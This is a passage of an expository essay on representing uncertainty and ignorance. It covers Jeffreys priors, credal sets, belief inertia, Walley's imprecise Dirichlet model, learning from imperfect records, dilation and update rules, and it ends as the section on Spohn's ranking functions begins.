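Jeffreys wanted a rule that would give the same prior in any coordinates. *Theory of Probability revisited* (2008) describes how he derived priors in his textbook from the sampling distribution, using Fisher information, which measures how well the data from an experiment can be expected to distinguish a value of the unknown quantity from nearby values. The prior density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information.

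For a trial that succeeds or fails, the Fisher information about the success rate θ is 1/(θ(1−θ)), which gives the prior in the table. The Fisher information about the log-odds of success is θ(1−θ), so an agent working in log-odds would use a density proportional to √(θ(1−θ)). Converting this density to the scale of rates multiplies it by 1/(θ(1−θ)), which again gives 1/√(θ(1−θ)). The rule therefore produces the same prior whether an agent works in rates or log-odds, and after one success either agent predicts another with probability 3/4.

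However, the textbook section *The likelihood principle and reference priors* warns that Jeffreys' prior depends on the experiment the agent plans to perform, and so on its intentions. Suppose the agent planned to repeat the repair until the first success, and the first attempt succeeded. The Fisher information is then 1/(θ²(1−θ)), and Jeffreys' rule leads to a credence of 2/3 in another success. If the agent had planned to stop after one trial, its credence would be 3/4. In both cases it has seen one success in one trial, and its plans are not evidence about whether the repair works.

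The rule could settle the box factory problem in the same way. Jeffreys' prior is uniform in length if the agent will measure the sides with an instrument whose typical error is the same at every length, and uniform in area if it will measure the faces with an instrument whose typical error is the same at every area. The credence for small boxes is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. But Jeffreys' prior is still a definite opinion. An agent that gives a credence of 0.59 to rates between 0.1 and 0.9 would bet on that range at nearly three to two, which is odd if it knows nothing about the rate.

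### A distribution over probabilities

A distribution over a coin's unknown rate of heads lets an agent distinguish the tested coin from the mystery coin. Such a distribution is often called *second-order* because it assigns probabilities to probabilities. Suppose the agent began with a uniform prior for each coin. After fifty heads in a hundred tosses of the tested coin, nearly all its credence for that coin is on rates close to 0.5, while its credence for the mystery coin is still spread evenly from 0 to 1. Both distributions average 0.5, but heads on the next toss would raise the agent's credence in heads to 0.505 for the tested coin and 0.667 for the mystery coin. The credence for the tested coin is more resistant to new evidence, a property Brian Skyrms calls *resiliency*. Even before another toss, the agent's credence in two heads in a row is about 1/4 for the tested coin and 1/3 for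 the mystery coin.

An agent with precise credences can record weight of evidence, provided it has credences about more than the next toss. But it still assigns a value of 50 cents to a ticket that pays a dollar if the next toss lands heads, whether the coin is the tested one or the untested one. Many people would rather bet on the tested coin, but they can't justify that preference by the resiliency of their credence unless they also change the rule for valuing bets.

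Suppose the agent draws a coin from a bag in which it knows that every bias is equally common. Its distribution over the coin's bias should be uniform, because it has excellent evidence that it should be. But if a uniform distribution also represents knowing nothing, the agent has the same beliefs about this coin as about the mystery coin. This is the same ambiguity one level up, and a distribution over distributions would move it up again.

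### Is one number enough?

In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that an agent's credence doesn't need to show how much the agent knows. He gives 50 per cent for a fair coin, for a coin that is probably biased in an unknown direction, and for an unidentified process whose outcomes he has split into two groups and arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". In his view, the number describes how likely each outcome is, and people who want to know how much evidence is behind it can ask. He says ordinary language works the same way. "No" is the right answer both to whether vaccines cause autism and to whether drinking monkey blood does, although there are dozens of good studies on the first question and none on the second.

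Alexander also points to the forecasting team Samotsvety. Events to which it gives a 17 per cent chance happen about 17 per cent of the time, and an oil trader who relied on its figures would do better than one who picked numbers at random. If the team had to replace 17 per cent with "unlikely", clients would lose useful information. This is a strong argument for giving numbers when forecasters have relevant knowledge and a track record, but it helps less in choosing a number when the agent knows nothing. Alexander would then give a yes-or-no question 50 per cent, and he thinks people who balk at this do know something relevant. But "the next box has sides of at most 1 metre" is also a yes-or-no question, and the agent could as easily have asked which of four ranges the area falls in, which would suggest a different probability. His example of an unidentified process avoids this problem because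 he chose the labels arbitrarily, which is itself a reason to treat them alike.

*Imprecise Probability in Epistemology* (Elkin, 2017) describes a related problem raised by the philosopher John Norton. If an agent is completely ignorant about a proposition, it should treat the proposition and its negation alike. But if the agent knows nothing about any of a hundred alternatives, the principle of indifference gives each one a credence of 0.01 and its negation 0.99. A credence of 0.01 is also right for a claim that the agent has strong evidence against, so the number doesn't distinguish ignorance from disbelief.

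### Credal sets

A credal set contains many probability distributions, so the agent does not have to choose one. The *lower probability* of a proposition A is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to A, and the *upper probability* is the largest. If these probabilities approach a limit without reaching it, as in an open range, the lower or upper probability is that limit. The upper probability of A equals 1 minus the lower probability of not-A.

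Credal sets can arise from precise judgements. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 that a pump's alarm works and 0.8 that the operator's phone works, but doesn't know how the two are related. The probability that both work is at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 and at most 0.8. If the agent picked 0.72, it would be assuming without evidence that the two are independent. The set of all distributions compatible with its judgements gives "both work" a lower probability of 0.7 and an upper probability of 0.8.

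Joyce, Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley all argue that this kind of belief can be the right response to evidence. Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* quotes Joyce calling imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence", and Levi describing a clear-headed judgement that a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Levi distinguishes an agent with an imprecise credence from one that has a precise credence but can't work out what it is. On his view, even an agent with perfect insight into its own mind may have no precise credence.

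Such an agent can also refuse both sides of a bet. An agent with a precise credence must regard at least one side as acceptable, because if buying a ticket has a negative expected value, selling it at the same price has a positive one. Bruno de Finetti's standard betting argument for precise probabilities assumes this. Suppose an agent would pay at most 30 cents for a dollar ticket on heads, and at most 30 cents for one on tails. If it had to sell every ticket it declined to buy, someone could make it sell both at 40 cents. It would collect 80 cents and have to pay out a dollar however the coin landed. Walley allows the agent to refuse both sides, and the agent meets his weaker standard of coherence exactly when its highest buying prices are the lower probabilities of some credal set. How it should choose when it can't refuse is a separate problem.

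Joyce proposed in 2005 that an agent represent its uncertainty about the mystery coin with a *vacuous belief*, a set that contains every probability of heads from 0 to 1. If the agent is sure that the tested coin is fair, its set for that coin contains only 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple measure, taken from Huber, of how much the evidence leaves open about A's probability: add the lower probabilities of A and not-A, and subtract the total from 1. The result is 0 for the fair coin and 1 for the mystery coin. For an agent with precise credences, the result is always 0, even when the agent has no evidence about A.

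A third state arises when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about how often a coin lands heads, one saying 20 per cent and the other 80 per cent.

| Form of belief | Known to be fair | Nothing known | Conflicting witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single credence in heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distribution over rates | All on 0.5 | Spread out, in a shape the designer has to choose | Half near 0.2 and half near 0.8 |
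| Credal set, shown as a range | 0.5 only | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

Both richer forms can represent these three states differently. The distribution over rates shows the conflict more clearly because it has two peaks. The width of a credal range is a poor measure of the weight of evidence. If the witnesses had reported 1 per cent and 99 per cent, their testimony would have produced almost the same range as no testimony. However, a credal set can distinguish the mystery coin from the coin out of the well-understood bag, because it uses many distributions to represent ignorance about the mystery coin and only one for the coin from the bag.

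Bradley explains the difference in terms of symmetry. When the agent knows that a coin is fair, every member of the committee treats heads and tails alike. When it merely has no reason to favour either side, only the committee as a whole has to treat them alike, so a member who gives heads 0.7 must be matched by one who gives it 0.3. This weaker symmetry also deals with the box factory. The set of all distributions gives a range of 0 to 1 to "at most 1 metre", "more than 1 metre" and each of the four ranges of area, so it favours neither the description by length nor the one by area. It is the only coherent credal set that stays the same however one rearranges the possibilities. But it also stays equally wide however much evidence arrives, a problem known as belief inertia.

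### Three urns

The full range from 0 to 1 seems to misdescribe how confident an agent should be, even before any evidence arrives. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard (2013) describes two urns. The agent is certain that the urn called GREEN contains only green marbles, and knows nothing about the colours in the urn called MYSTERY. If a marble is drawn from each, the agent should clearly be more confident that the one from GREEN will be green. On the standard reading of credal sets, an agent is definitely more confident of one proposition than another only if every member of the set gives the first a higher probability. So every member must give "the marble from MYSTERY is green" a probability below 1, and the range can't run from 0 to 1.

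A defender could remove the end points, 0 and 1, and keep everything between them. Rinard replies with GREENEXCEPT, an urn of a million marbles, all green except one white one. The agent's credence in drawing green from it should be exactly 0.999999. The agent should still be more confident of drawing green from GREENEXCEPT than from MYSTERY, so no member of its credal set may assign 0.999999 or more to drawing green from MYSTERY. The open range from 0 to 1 covers the whole log-odds scale, but this comparison excludes everything from +60 decibels up.

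Rinard acknowledges that the argument assumes the committee reading. Someone who keeps both that reading and the full range has to say that there is no fact about whether the agent is more confident in GREENEXCEPT than in an urn it knows nothing about, which is hard to accept.

Rinard thinks two ideas made the full range attractive. The first is that an agent without evidence has no grounds for excluding any probability. But an agent without evidence should be far from certain, which is a reason to exclude probabilities near 0 and 1. The second is that the agent doesn't know the objective chance of drawing green, so some member should match each possible chance. Joyce himself rejects this. If a fair coin toss determined whether an urn contains only blue balls or only red ones, the chance of drawing blue is now either 0 or 1, but he holds that every member should still give blue a probability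 of exactly 0.5. An agent can consider a chance possible even if no member assigns that probability.

Other comparisons seem to favour the principle of indifference. In *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, Wilcox appeals to the intuition that the more colours an unknown urn might contain, the less confident one should be of drawing any given colour. An agent that expresses ignorance with the full range of probabilities, from 0 to 1, gives the same range for two possible colours as for a thousand. But with a thousand colours, indifference makes the agent 99.9 per cent sure that the marble won't be red, even though it has no evidence for this.

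Rinard (2014) proves in *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability* that using a narrower range to represent ignorance, say from 0.1 to 0.9, would not solve the box factory. Suppose the agent gives this range to both ranges of length and all four ranges of area. Some member then gives the smallest area 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for the other three together, but each of them needs at least 0.1. The same happens with any range that stops short of 0 and 1. If a proposition and its negation are to share a range, it must be symmetrical around 0.5, so whenever one area gets the highest value allowed, the other three have to split the lowest value between them. Bradley's solution to the box factory keeps the range open from 0 to 1 for a single prediction and limits λ instead, so the GREENEXCEPT argument still applies to it.

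Any particular end point is also hard to defend. The comparison with GREENEXCEPT seems just as convincing if one marble in a thousand is white and much less convincing if one in three is, but nobody can say exactly where it stops being convincing. Rinard compares this to asking for the first shade in a spectrum that is not definitely red. She suggests that when we describe the agent's credence with the range from 0.00001 to 0.99999, we should mean only that the numbers outside it are definitely not its credence, and leave open what is true of the numbers inside. Several ranges can then be accurate at once, some more specific than others, and none has to be the complete description. This is a good solution for someone describing a person's beliefs, but a program has to store one particular set and calculate with it, so its designer still has to choose the end points.

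## Can an agent that starts in complete ignorance learn?

For the agent with the new pump, the range for a failure runs from −70 to −30 decibels. When an alarm sounds, the agent conditions each member of its credal set on the alarm and drops any member that gave the alarm probability 0. Statisticians call this the *generalized Bayes rule*, and Bradley notes that no other coherent update gives more informative results.

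| Alarms so far | Range in decibels | Range in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70 to −30 | 0.0000001 to 0.001 |
| 1 | −50 to −10 | 0.00001 to 0.09 |
| 2 | −30 to +10 | 0.001 to 0.91 |
| 3 | −10 to +30 | 0.09 to 0.999 |
| 5 | +30 to +70 | 0.999 to 0.9999999 |

Each alarm adds 20 decibels to every member's log-odds that the pump has failed, so the range stays 40 decibels wide. On the probability scale, the range first widens to cover most of the interval from 0 to 1 and then narrows near 1. After five alarms, even the lowest probability that the pump has failed is close to 1.

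An agent with a vacuous belief starts with every credence from 0 to 1, a range that runs from minus infinity to plus infinity in decibels. Adding 20 decibels to every member of this set leaves the range unchanged. For any credence strictly between 0 and 1, some member started 20 decibels lower and moves up to it, while members at exactly 0 or 1 do not move. The same holds for any finite likelihood ratio, and so for any finite number of such pieces of evidence, because their combined ratio is also finite.

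In Rinard's example, either all the marbles in an urn are green or only a tenth are. A green marble is ten times as probable on the first hypothesis, so each one drawn (and put back) multiplies the odds of "all green" by 10. After one green marble, the member of the agent's set that started with a credence of 1/11 in "all green" is at 0.5. After four billion green marbles in a row, the member that started at odds of 1 to 10^(4 billion) is at 0.5. The agent's credence in "all green" still ranges from 0 to 1, although the agent should obviously think it more likely than not.

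In this example, cutting off the ends of the range solves the problem. If the agent starts with a range from −60 to +60 decibels, seven green marbles raise the whole range above even odds. This works because a green marble supports "all green" equally strongly under every member of the range, which is often not true in other cases.

### Stubborn members

In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder works through Joyce's mystery coin example of this failure to narrow, which is called belief inertia. An agent watches a thousand tosses of the coin, of which 500 land heads. If it started with a vacuous set, it still has the full range of probabilities for heads on the next toss, even though the evidence would seem to entitle it to a narrow range around 0.5.

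Some members of a vacuous set are bizarre. Bradley describes one that gives heads 0.5 on each of two tosses but is nearly certain that the tosses will differ, so that seeing heads convinces it that tails is next. One might blame such members for the inertia and throw them out. Suppose, then, that the agent keeps only members that learn from frequencies in the ordinary way. Each has λ imaginary tosses, like the priors for the repair procedure, but can start from any credence γ in heads. After h heads in n real tosses, its credence in heads is

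$$\frac{\lambda\gamma + h}{\lambda + n}.$$

Of three members that all start at 0.9, the one with λ = 2 moves to 0.501 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the one with λ = 1,000 moves to 0.7, and the one with λ = 1,000,000 moves only to 0.8996. Given enough tosses, each would get arbitrarily close to the truth. But no number of tosses is enough for all the members at once, because the set always contains others with a larger λ. The range therefore stays at 0 to 1 even though every member is learning.

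Joyce suggested, without endorsing it, that an agent could avoid this problem by excluding members whose starting credence is too close to 0 or 1, along with any that rule out a whole band of biases in advance. Vallinder proves that this fails. Suppose the agent allows only starting credences between 0.1 and 0.9. After the thousand tosses, every value in that range is still the credence of some member. For example, a member that started at 0.85 with 6,000 imaginary tosses now has a credence of 0.8. If all thousand tosses had landed heads, the range would have grown to between 0.1 and 1, because members with few imaginary tosses would have moved up while those with very many would have barely changed.

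### How far the problem spreads

Joyce accepts inertia for the mystery coin. "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance," he writes, because learning requires earlier views about how data should change one's opinions. This is reasonable for one odd coin, but Vallinder replies that an agent with Joyce's reasons for using sets would be unable to learn about nearly everything.

Those reasons amount to a rule that the credal set should contain every probability distribution compatible with the evidence, and no others. Vallinder applies the rule to an agent that has no evidence yet. A few constraints still apply. For example, if the agent learns that the objective chance of an event is 0.3, every distribution in the set should give that event a probability of 0.3. But such constraints only restrict what the agent should believe if it learns something. They exclude no starting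 credence between 0 and 1 in any proposition that could be either true or false, so the agent starts with the full range of credences in every such proposition.

It then has trouble leaving that range. Learning the chance of an event would help, but, as the coin example shows, the agent cannot learn chances from frequencies. It might infer that a coin is fair from its symmetrical shape, but only if it already believes that factors such as the time of day make no difference to how coins land. That belief comes from physical theories, for which the agent also has the full range. It might defer to an expert if it could become confident that the person is an expert. Vallinder concludes that the agent will keep the full range for every proposition that its evidence neither entails nor contradicts. It could still judge four heads in a row more likely than five, since all members agree on that,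 but it could no longer make most of the comparisons that people make every day.

As Vallinder acknowledges, the argument doesn't refute credal sets in general. It applies only if the set must include every credence function the evidence allows. An agent with a single credence function could also adopt a very stubborn prior, and perhaps the evidence wouldn't rule it out. But that agent would be free to choose a different prior, whereas Joyce's agent must include the stubborn ones in its set.

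### Limiting the stubbornness

Bradley's diagnosis is that previous attempts removed the wrong members. The trouble comes from large values of λ, so the agent can allow every starting credence between 0 and 1 as long as it limits λ. The statistician Peter Walley had already built a model on this idea, the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, which he presented in 1996. It fixes the number of imaginary trials, which Walley calls s, and lets the starting credence take every value between 0 and 1. After n successes in N trials, the members' credences in another success fill the range from

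$$\frac{n}{N+s} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{n+s}{N+s}.$$

The lower end comes from members whose imaginary trials were nearly all failures, and the upper end from those whose imaginary trials were nearly all successes. Before any real trials, the range is 0 to 1. With s = 2, seven successes in ten trials narrow it to between 7/12 and 9/12, or 0.583 to 0.75.

| Successes and trials | Range with s = 2 | Range with s = 10 |
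|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 7 in 10 | 0.583 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| 70 in 100 | 0.686 to 0.706 | 0.636 to 0.727 |
| 700 in 1,000 | 0.699 to 0.701 | 0.693 to 0.703 |

The width is s/(N + s) whatever the results, so a larger s makes the agent more cautious. Setting a maximum for λ instead of a fixed value gives the same range.

The model also works with any number of categories, and the range for one category doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides the others. Suppose an agent draws ten marbles from an unknown urn and seven are green. With s = 2, its range for green is 0.583 to 0.75 whether it distinguishes two colours or a thousand. An agent with a single prior spread evenly over all possible mixtures of colours would give green a probability of 8/12, or 0.67, if it recognised two colours, and 8/1,010, or 0.008, if it recognised a thousand.

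So an agent can begin with the full range of probabilities for the next toss and still learn, but it isn't completely ignorant. With s = 2, every member of its set gives a probability of at least 2/3 to the first two tosses landing the same way. The agent can learn because this opinion makes each toss informative about the next. A larger s weakens the opinion and slows the learning. Statisticians call such a set *near-ignorant*, since it is vacuous about some questions but not others. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) recommends near-ignorant sets to machine-learning researchers because a completely vacuous set may make learning from data impossible. It suggests making the set vacuous about the questions that matter most to the analysis.

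### Records that may be wrong

Walley's model assumes that the agent sees every result correctly. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) dropped that assumption in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*. In their version, the agent can't see the true result. It sees only what an observer records, and the observer has a known probability of writing down each wrong result. If every true result has some chance, however small, of producing every possible record, the agent's probability range for the next true result stays at 0 to 1 after any amount of data.

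Suppose that an inspector logs whether each repair worked and gets one entry in a thousand wrong. The agent uses s = 2, and one of its members starts with a credence of one in a million that a repair will work. The first entry records a success. If the log were perfect, this member's credence in another success would jump to 1/3. But a mistaken entry had a probability of about one in a thousand, and a real success only one in a million, so given this member's starting credence, the entry is probably a mistake. Its credence in a success next time therefore rises only to about 0.0003.

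Adding more entries to the log doesn't help. If no repair had worked, seven recorded successes in ten would require seven mistakes, which has a probability of about 10⁻²¹. Under a member that started at 10⁻³⁰, seven mistakes are still the more probable explanation, and the next repair has less than one chance in a trillion of working. However long the log is, the set contains a member extreme enough that the recorded successes are still probably mistakes. Under members at the other extreme, the recorded failures are probably mistakes, so the upper end stays at 1.

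This is the same problem as the four billion marbles, expressed in decibels. A log entry with an error rate of one in a thousand multiplies the odds by about 999, or 30 decibels, but adding any finite number of decibels to a range that is unbounded in both directions leaves it unchanged. A perfect record is infinitely strong evidence against "no repair ever works", and Walley's model could escape complete ignorance about the next repair only because it assumed evidence of that strength. An agent that accepts Yudkowsky's advice never to treat an observation as infallible must therefore give up either that assumption or the most extreme members of its set.

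Very few members of the set raise the upper probability to 1. In one example from Piatti and colleagues, an observer with an error rate of 20 per cent records 12 results of one kind and 23 of the other. When the researchers plotted the prediction for the first kind against the members' starting credences, the upper probability appeared to be about 0.34. They could see the curve climb to 1 only when they magnified the part of the graph with starting credences above 0.99999.

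Making the error rate itself uncertain, with any continuous distribution, still leaves the range at 0 to 1. Applying Walley's model to the records, which the agent sees perfectly, and correcting for errors afterwards can produce impossible probabilities. For example, with no recorded successes in ten trials, s = 2 and an error rate of 20 per cent, the corrected upper probability of a success is below zero. Learning becomes possible again if some kinds of mistake cannot happen. If the inspector sometimes misses a success but never invents one, a recorded success raises the lower probability above 0, while the upper probability stays at 1.

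Piatti (2006) recounts in *Learning Under Prior Ignorance* that computer simulations first revealed the problem in July 2004. His thesis extends the result beyond Walley's model to near-ignorant sets in general and to many kinds of indirect observation. It also offers a repair for yes-or-no results with a small error rate. An agent that has a short log and a very reliable inspector doesn't normally expect the log to contain any mistakes. If the designer requires every member of the set to share this expectation, the nearly certain members drop out and the remaining set learns. Its ranges can be made arbitrarily close to the original model's, depending on the error rate and how strictly the designer applies the requirement.

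The problem also depends on what the agent is trying to learn. Benavoli and Zaffalon (2011), in *A discussion on learning and prior ignorance for sets of priors*, studied a large family of standard statistical models and found that a near-ignorant agent can learn from imperfect observations only when the observations can average out to any number, positive or negative. One example is a quantity measured with bell-shaped errors. Each member of the set of priors may start with any guess about the quantity, but the guess counts as a limited number of imaginary readings, and the size of the guess times that number cannot exceed a limit c. If c is 5, a guess of 5,000 degrees can count for at most a thousandth of a reading. After ten readings that average 20 degrees, with a typical error of one degree, the members' estimates run from about 19.5 to 20.5, although their initial guesses covered every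 possible number. Benavoli and Zaffalon prove that such a set still converges when a second source of error corrupts the readings, provided that each member would converge by itself.

A success rate is bounded at 0 and 1, and a member of the set can move towards either bound until it assigns a probability of almost 1 to every trial having the same result, while keeping all s of its imaginary trials. Counts, such as the number of alarms in a day, are bounded only at zero. For counts, the upper estimate can come down, but the lower one stays at zero. Changing coordinates doesn't help. Benavoli and Zaffalon already express the success rate in log-odds, which cover the whole line, but the average of a series of successes and failures still has to lie between 0 and 1.

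### When learning widens a belief

Evidence can also make a precise belief vague, an effect called *dilation*. I. J. Good described it in 1974, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied it in depth in 1993. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) illustrates it with an example from Andrew Gelman. The world's best boxer is about to fight the world's best wrestler, and someone will toss a fair coin. The agent's probability that the boxer wins ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and the fight and the coin are independent under every probability function in the agent's set. Afterwards, a witness who saw both results reports only whether they "matched", meaning that the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

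If a member assigns probability p to the boxer winning, it assigns p/2 to "heads and the boxer wins" and p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 to a match. Its credence in heads given a match is therefore p.

| Member | Boxer wins | Heads, before the report | Heads, after "match" | Heads, after "no match" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Highest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Range of the set | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

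The agent was certain that the coin was fair, but after either report its credence in heads ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If one report would raise a single credence, the other must lower it, and each member in the table obeys that rule. The range widens both times because the member with the lowest credence in heads after one report has the highest after the other.

There is a good case for this result, though it looks strange. Once the agent knows that the coin landed heads exactly when the boxer won, it must give both events the same range of probabilities. Either it becomes vague about the coin or it forms a precise opinion about the fight, and the witness has said nothing about who fights better. Another example from Gong and Meng makes the vagueness seem natural. A lottery assigns two treatments to two patients, Oreta and Tang. Before the draw, Oreta's probability of improving more than Tang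 is 1/2 by symmetry. After the draw, it depends on which treatment is better, and an agent that knows nothing about the treatments has a range of 0 to 1. The 1/2 came from the lottery, whose result the agent now knows. Still, an agent that foresees losing precision whatever it hears may prefer not to ask, and this affects how willing it is to accept correction.

### Other rules for updating a set

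Inertia and dilation both arise from conditioning every member of the set and keeping them all. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) points out that no single operation counts as "the" update for imprecise probabilities, so one could look for another rule. An obvious candidate is to discard members that predicted the evidence badly.

Vallinder considers a rule that keeps only members that assigned the evidence a probability above some threshold. In Rinard's urn, a member with credence p in "all green" assigns a green marble a probability of 0.1 + 0.9p. With a threshold of 0.5, the first green marble eliminates every member with p at or below 0.44, and conditioning takes the rest to between 0.89 and 1, so the inertia is gone after one draw. But the rule can give different results when the same evidence arrives in a different order, and it may leave no members at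 all. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. If the agent learns the results one by one, a member certain that the coin is fair survives, since it assigns each result 0.5. If the agent learns all ten at once, the rule eliminates that member, because it assigned that exact sequence a probability of 1/1,024. No fixed bias makes the sequence more probable, so the rule also eliminates every other member that is certain of a particular bias.

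A related rule, from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, keeps only the members of the set that assigned the evidence the highest probability. With the full range in Rinard's urn, drawing a green marble leaves only the member that assigned probability 1 to all the marbles being green. One draw therefore takes the agent from complete ignorance to complete certainty. If the next marble is white, the set becomes empty, because the remaining member assigned that draw probability 0.

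Gong and Meng compare the generalized Bayes rule with two others. *Dempster's rule* calculates the new upper probability of A by dividing the upper probability of "A and the evidence" by the upper probability of the evidence. The *Geometric rule* does the same with lower probabilities. They prove that an agent without prior information cannot learn by the generalized Bayes rule or the Geometric rule, however strong the data. The agent can learn by Dempster's rule, but that rule requires strong assumptions.

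The fight example shows what these assumptions are. Suppose that the agent knows nothing about the fight or how it relates to the coin. The upper probability of "heads and the boxer wins" is 1/2, and the upper probability of a match is 1, because for all the agent knows the two always match. Dempster's rule therefore gives the boxer an upper probability of 1/2 after a match. It gives the wrestler the same, so the boxer's probability is exactly 1/2. In effect, the rule has kept only the member on which the coin and the fight were perfectly linked from the start. It has dropped every member on which they were independent, although most people would expect a coin and a fight to be independent. A report of "no match" would also lead to exactly 1/2. So the agent knows in advance that it will have a precise opinion about the fight whatever the witness says, even though it has none now. This is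 at least as odd as dilation. The agent also can't settle matters by looking for where the rules agree, since Gong and Meng show that Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule can contradict each other about whether a belief should widen or narrow.

A less drastic option, suggested by Vallinder, is to keep every member of the set but give each a weight that grows or shrinks with the evidence. After 500 heads in a thousand tosses, the full range would remain, but most of the weight would be on members close to 0.5. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) develops a model of this kind, with higher-order confidence in the members, and argues, partly on the basis of a conjecture, that it effectively eliminates inertia at the highest level. The designer would still need to choose the starting weights or use a set of possible weights instead, and an unrestricted set would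 presumably bring the inertia back.

One can also give up conditioning. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* defends a theory by the philosopher Henry Kyburg in which ranges come directly from what the agent knows about frequencies. If between 90 and 95 per cent of swans are white, the range for an unseen swan being white is 0.9 to 0.95. If the agent learns that the swan is Australian, and that between 1 and 5 per cent of Australian swans are white, the range becomes 0.01 to 0.05 because those figures are more specific. When a vague range and a precise one don't conflict, the agent uses the precise one. Any narrower relevant range therefore replaces the range from 0 to 1, so the agent can leave complete ignorance. However, the theory needs a separate account of how to infer frequencies from samples. It also breaks the usual link between what an agent believes now and the bets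 it should make on what it would believe after new evidence, which makes it an unattractive guide to decisions.

### The price of learning

Vallinder mainly objects that every repair within the usual framework gives up Joyce's reason for using sets, which was to avoid going beyond the evidence. An agent with no evidence has none to support a limit on stubbornness, a threshold or a narrower starting range. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* makes this objection to cutting off the ends of the range. If heads has an upper probability just below 1 on every toss, and the tosses are independent under every member of the set, then a long enough run of heads has an upper probability close to 0, although the agent has no evidence against such a run.

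Clinton Castro and Casey Hart argue similarly that anyone who wants credences free of arbitrary choices must keep all the members that learn from frequencies, however slowly. Bradley replies that rationality may require more than agreement with the evidence. For example, it could require that some amount of favourable evidence raise the lower probability to at least a stated level. If ten heads in ten tosses must raise it to at least 0.5, then 10/(10 + s) must be at least 0.5, so s can be at most 10. Any such requirement limits s and guarantees learning. Bradley thinks the right limit depends on how much risk of error an agent will accept, so two rational agents with the same evidence may have different ranges.

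This answers Castro and Hart only if an attitude to risk is a better basis for belief than an arbitrary number. Bradley's position is stronger for someone who builds a learning agent, because the alternative is an agent that never learns. The choice of s is also less drastic than the choice of a prior, since it affects how fast the range narrows but doesn't favour heads or tails. After a thousand tosses, the ranges for s = 2 and s = 10 differ by less than 0.01 at either end. Vallinder ends close to this view, allowing that an agent may choose its starting set partly by taste and that the fault of precise credences may then be that they go much further beyond the evidence than necessary. That is a weaker reason for using sets than Joyce's, and it no longer shows that a precise credence is irrational. If the records may be wrong, the agent must also exclude the members of the set on which contrary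 records are probably mistakes, however many there are.

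## How do ranking functions express belief and impossibility?

A credal set can represent an agent's lack of a definite opinion, but neither it nor a single probability specifies what the agent believes. People simply take many things to be true, such as that the shop is open or the car has fuel. They accept what follows from these beliefs and change their minds when a belief turns out to be wrong. In *Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988), Spohn wanted a theory of this yes-or-no belief that could account for evidence and learning as fully as probability theory does. Existing theories described what an agent accepts at one moment, but they did not adequately explain how its beliefs should change over time or how it should weigh reasons for and against them.

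### The lottery paradox

Defining plain belief as sufficiently high probability leads to contradictions if beliefs are closed under logic, so that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs. Suppose an agent believes whatever has a probability above 0.99, and a fair lottery has 5,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket has a 0.9998 probability of losing, so the agent believes of each one that it will lose. It must then also believe that all 5,000 tickets will lose, even though it is certain that one will win. This contradiction is called the *lottery paradox*, and raising the threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery brings it back.

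In *Ranking Theory*, Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn keep consistency and closure under logic as basic requirements on rational belief, though some philosophers conclude that closure is not required. They keep both since they think the purpose of deductive logic is to show what we must not believe and what we are committed to believing. The requirements apply to what a person is disposed to accept, so no one is expected to have every consequence of their beliefs consciously in mind. Spohn adds that truth is closed in the same way, since joining any number of truths with "and" produces another truth, whereas joining probable statements can produce an improbable one.

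### Why an order of plausibility is not enough

Spohn describes beliefs in terms of *possible worlds*, which are ways things could be, specified fully enough to answer every question the agent is considering. The agent takes some worlds seriously and believes whatever is true in all of them. If new information is compatible with its beliefs, it discards the worlds in which that information is false. If the information contradicts its beliefs, discarding those worlds would leave none, so the agent has to return to some that it had rejected. It therefore needs to know which rejected worlds are the most plausible.

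The standard theory of belief revision is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. In AGM, an agent ranks its beliefs by how reluctant it would be to give them up, and drops the weakest first. Huber's *Ranking Theory* gives an example in which this does not settle how to revise beliefs a second time. Sophia believes that it will rain on Tuesday, that Wednesday will be sunny and that weather forecasts are always right. On Monday she learns that the forecast is for rain on both days. Her belief about Wednesday is the weakest, so she gives it up. But Tuesday turns out to be sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are not always right. She cannot use AGM to decide which, because it changed her beliefs on Monday without giving her a new ranking.

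Spohn also tries two ways of updating the order. One moves every world in which the news is true ahead of every world in which it is false, which treats the news as almost beyond doubt. The other moves only the most plausible worlds in which the news is true to the front, so the agent would abandon the news as soon as any one consequence of its new beliefs turned out to be false. Under either method, the agent cannot in general undo a change, and the result of learning two unrelated pieces of news usually depends on which arrives first.

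He concludes that an update must specify how firmly the agent accepts the news, and that the agent must store the distances between worlds as well as their order. Similarly, race officials can impose a two-second penalty if they have the runners' times, but not if they know only the finishing order.

### The axioms

A ranking function, written κ, gives each world a grade of disbelief, with at least one world at 0. The rank of a proposition is the lowest grade among the worlds in which it is true. This gives three axioms:

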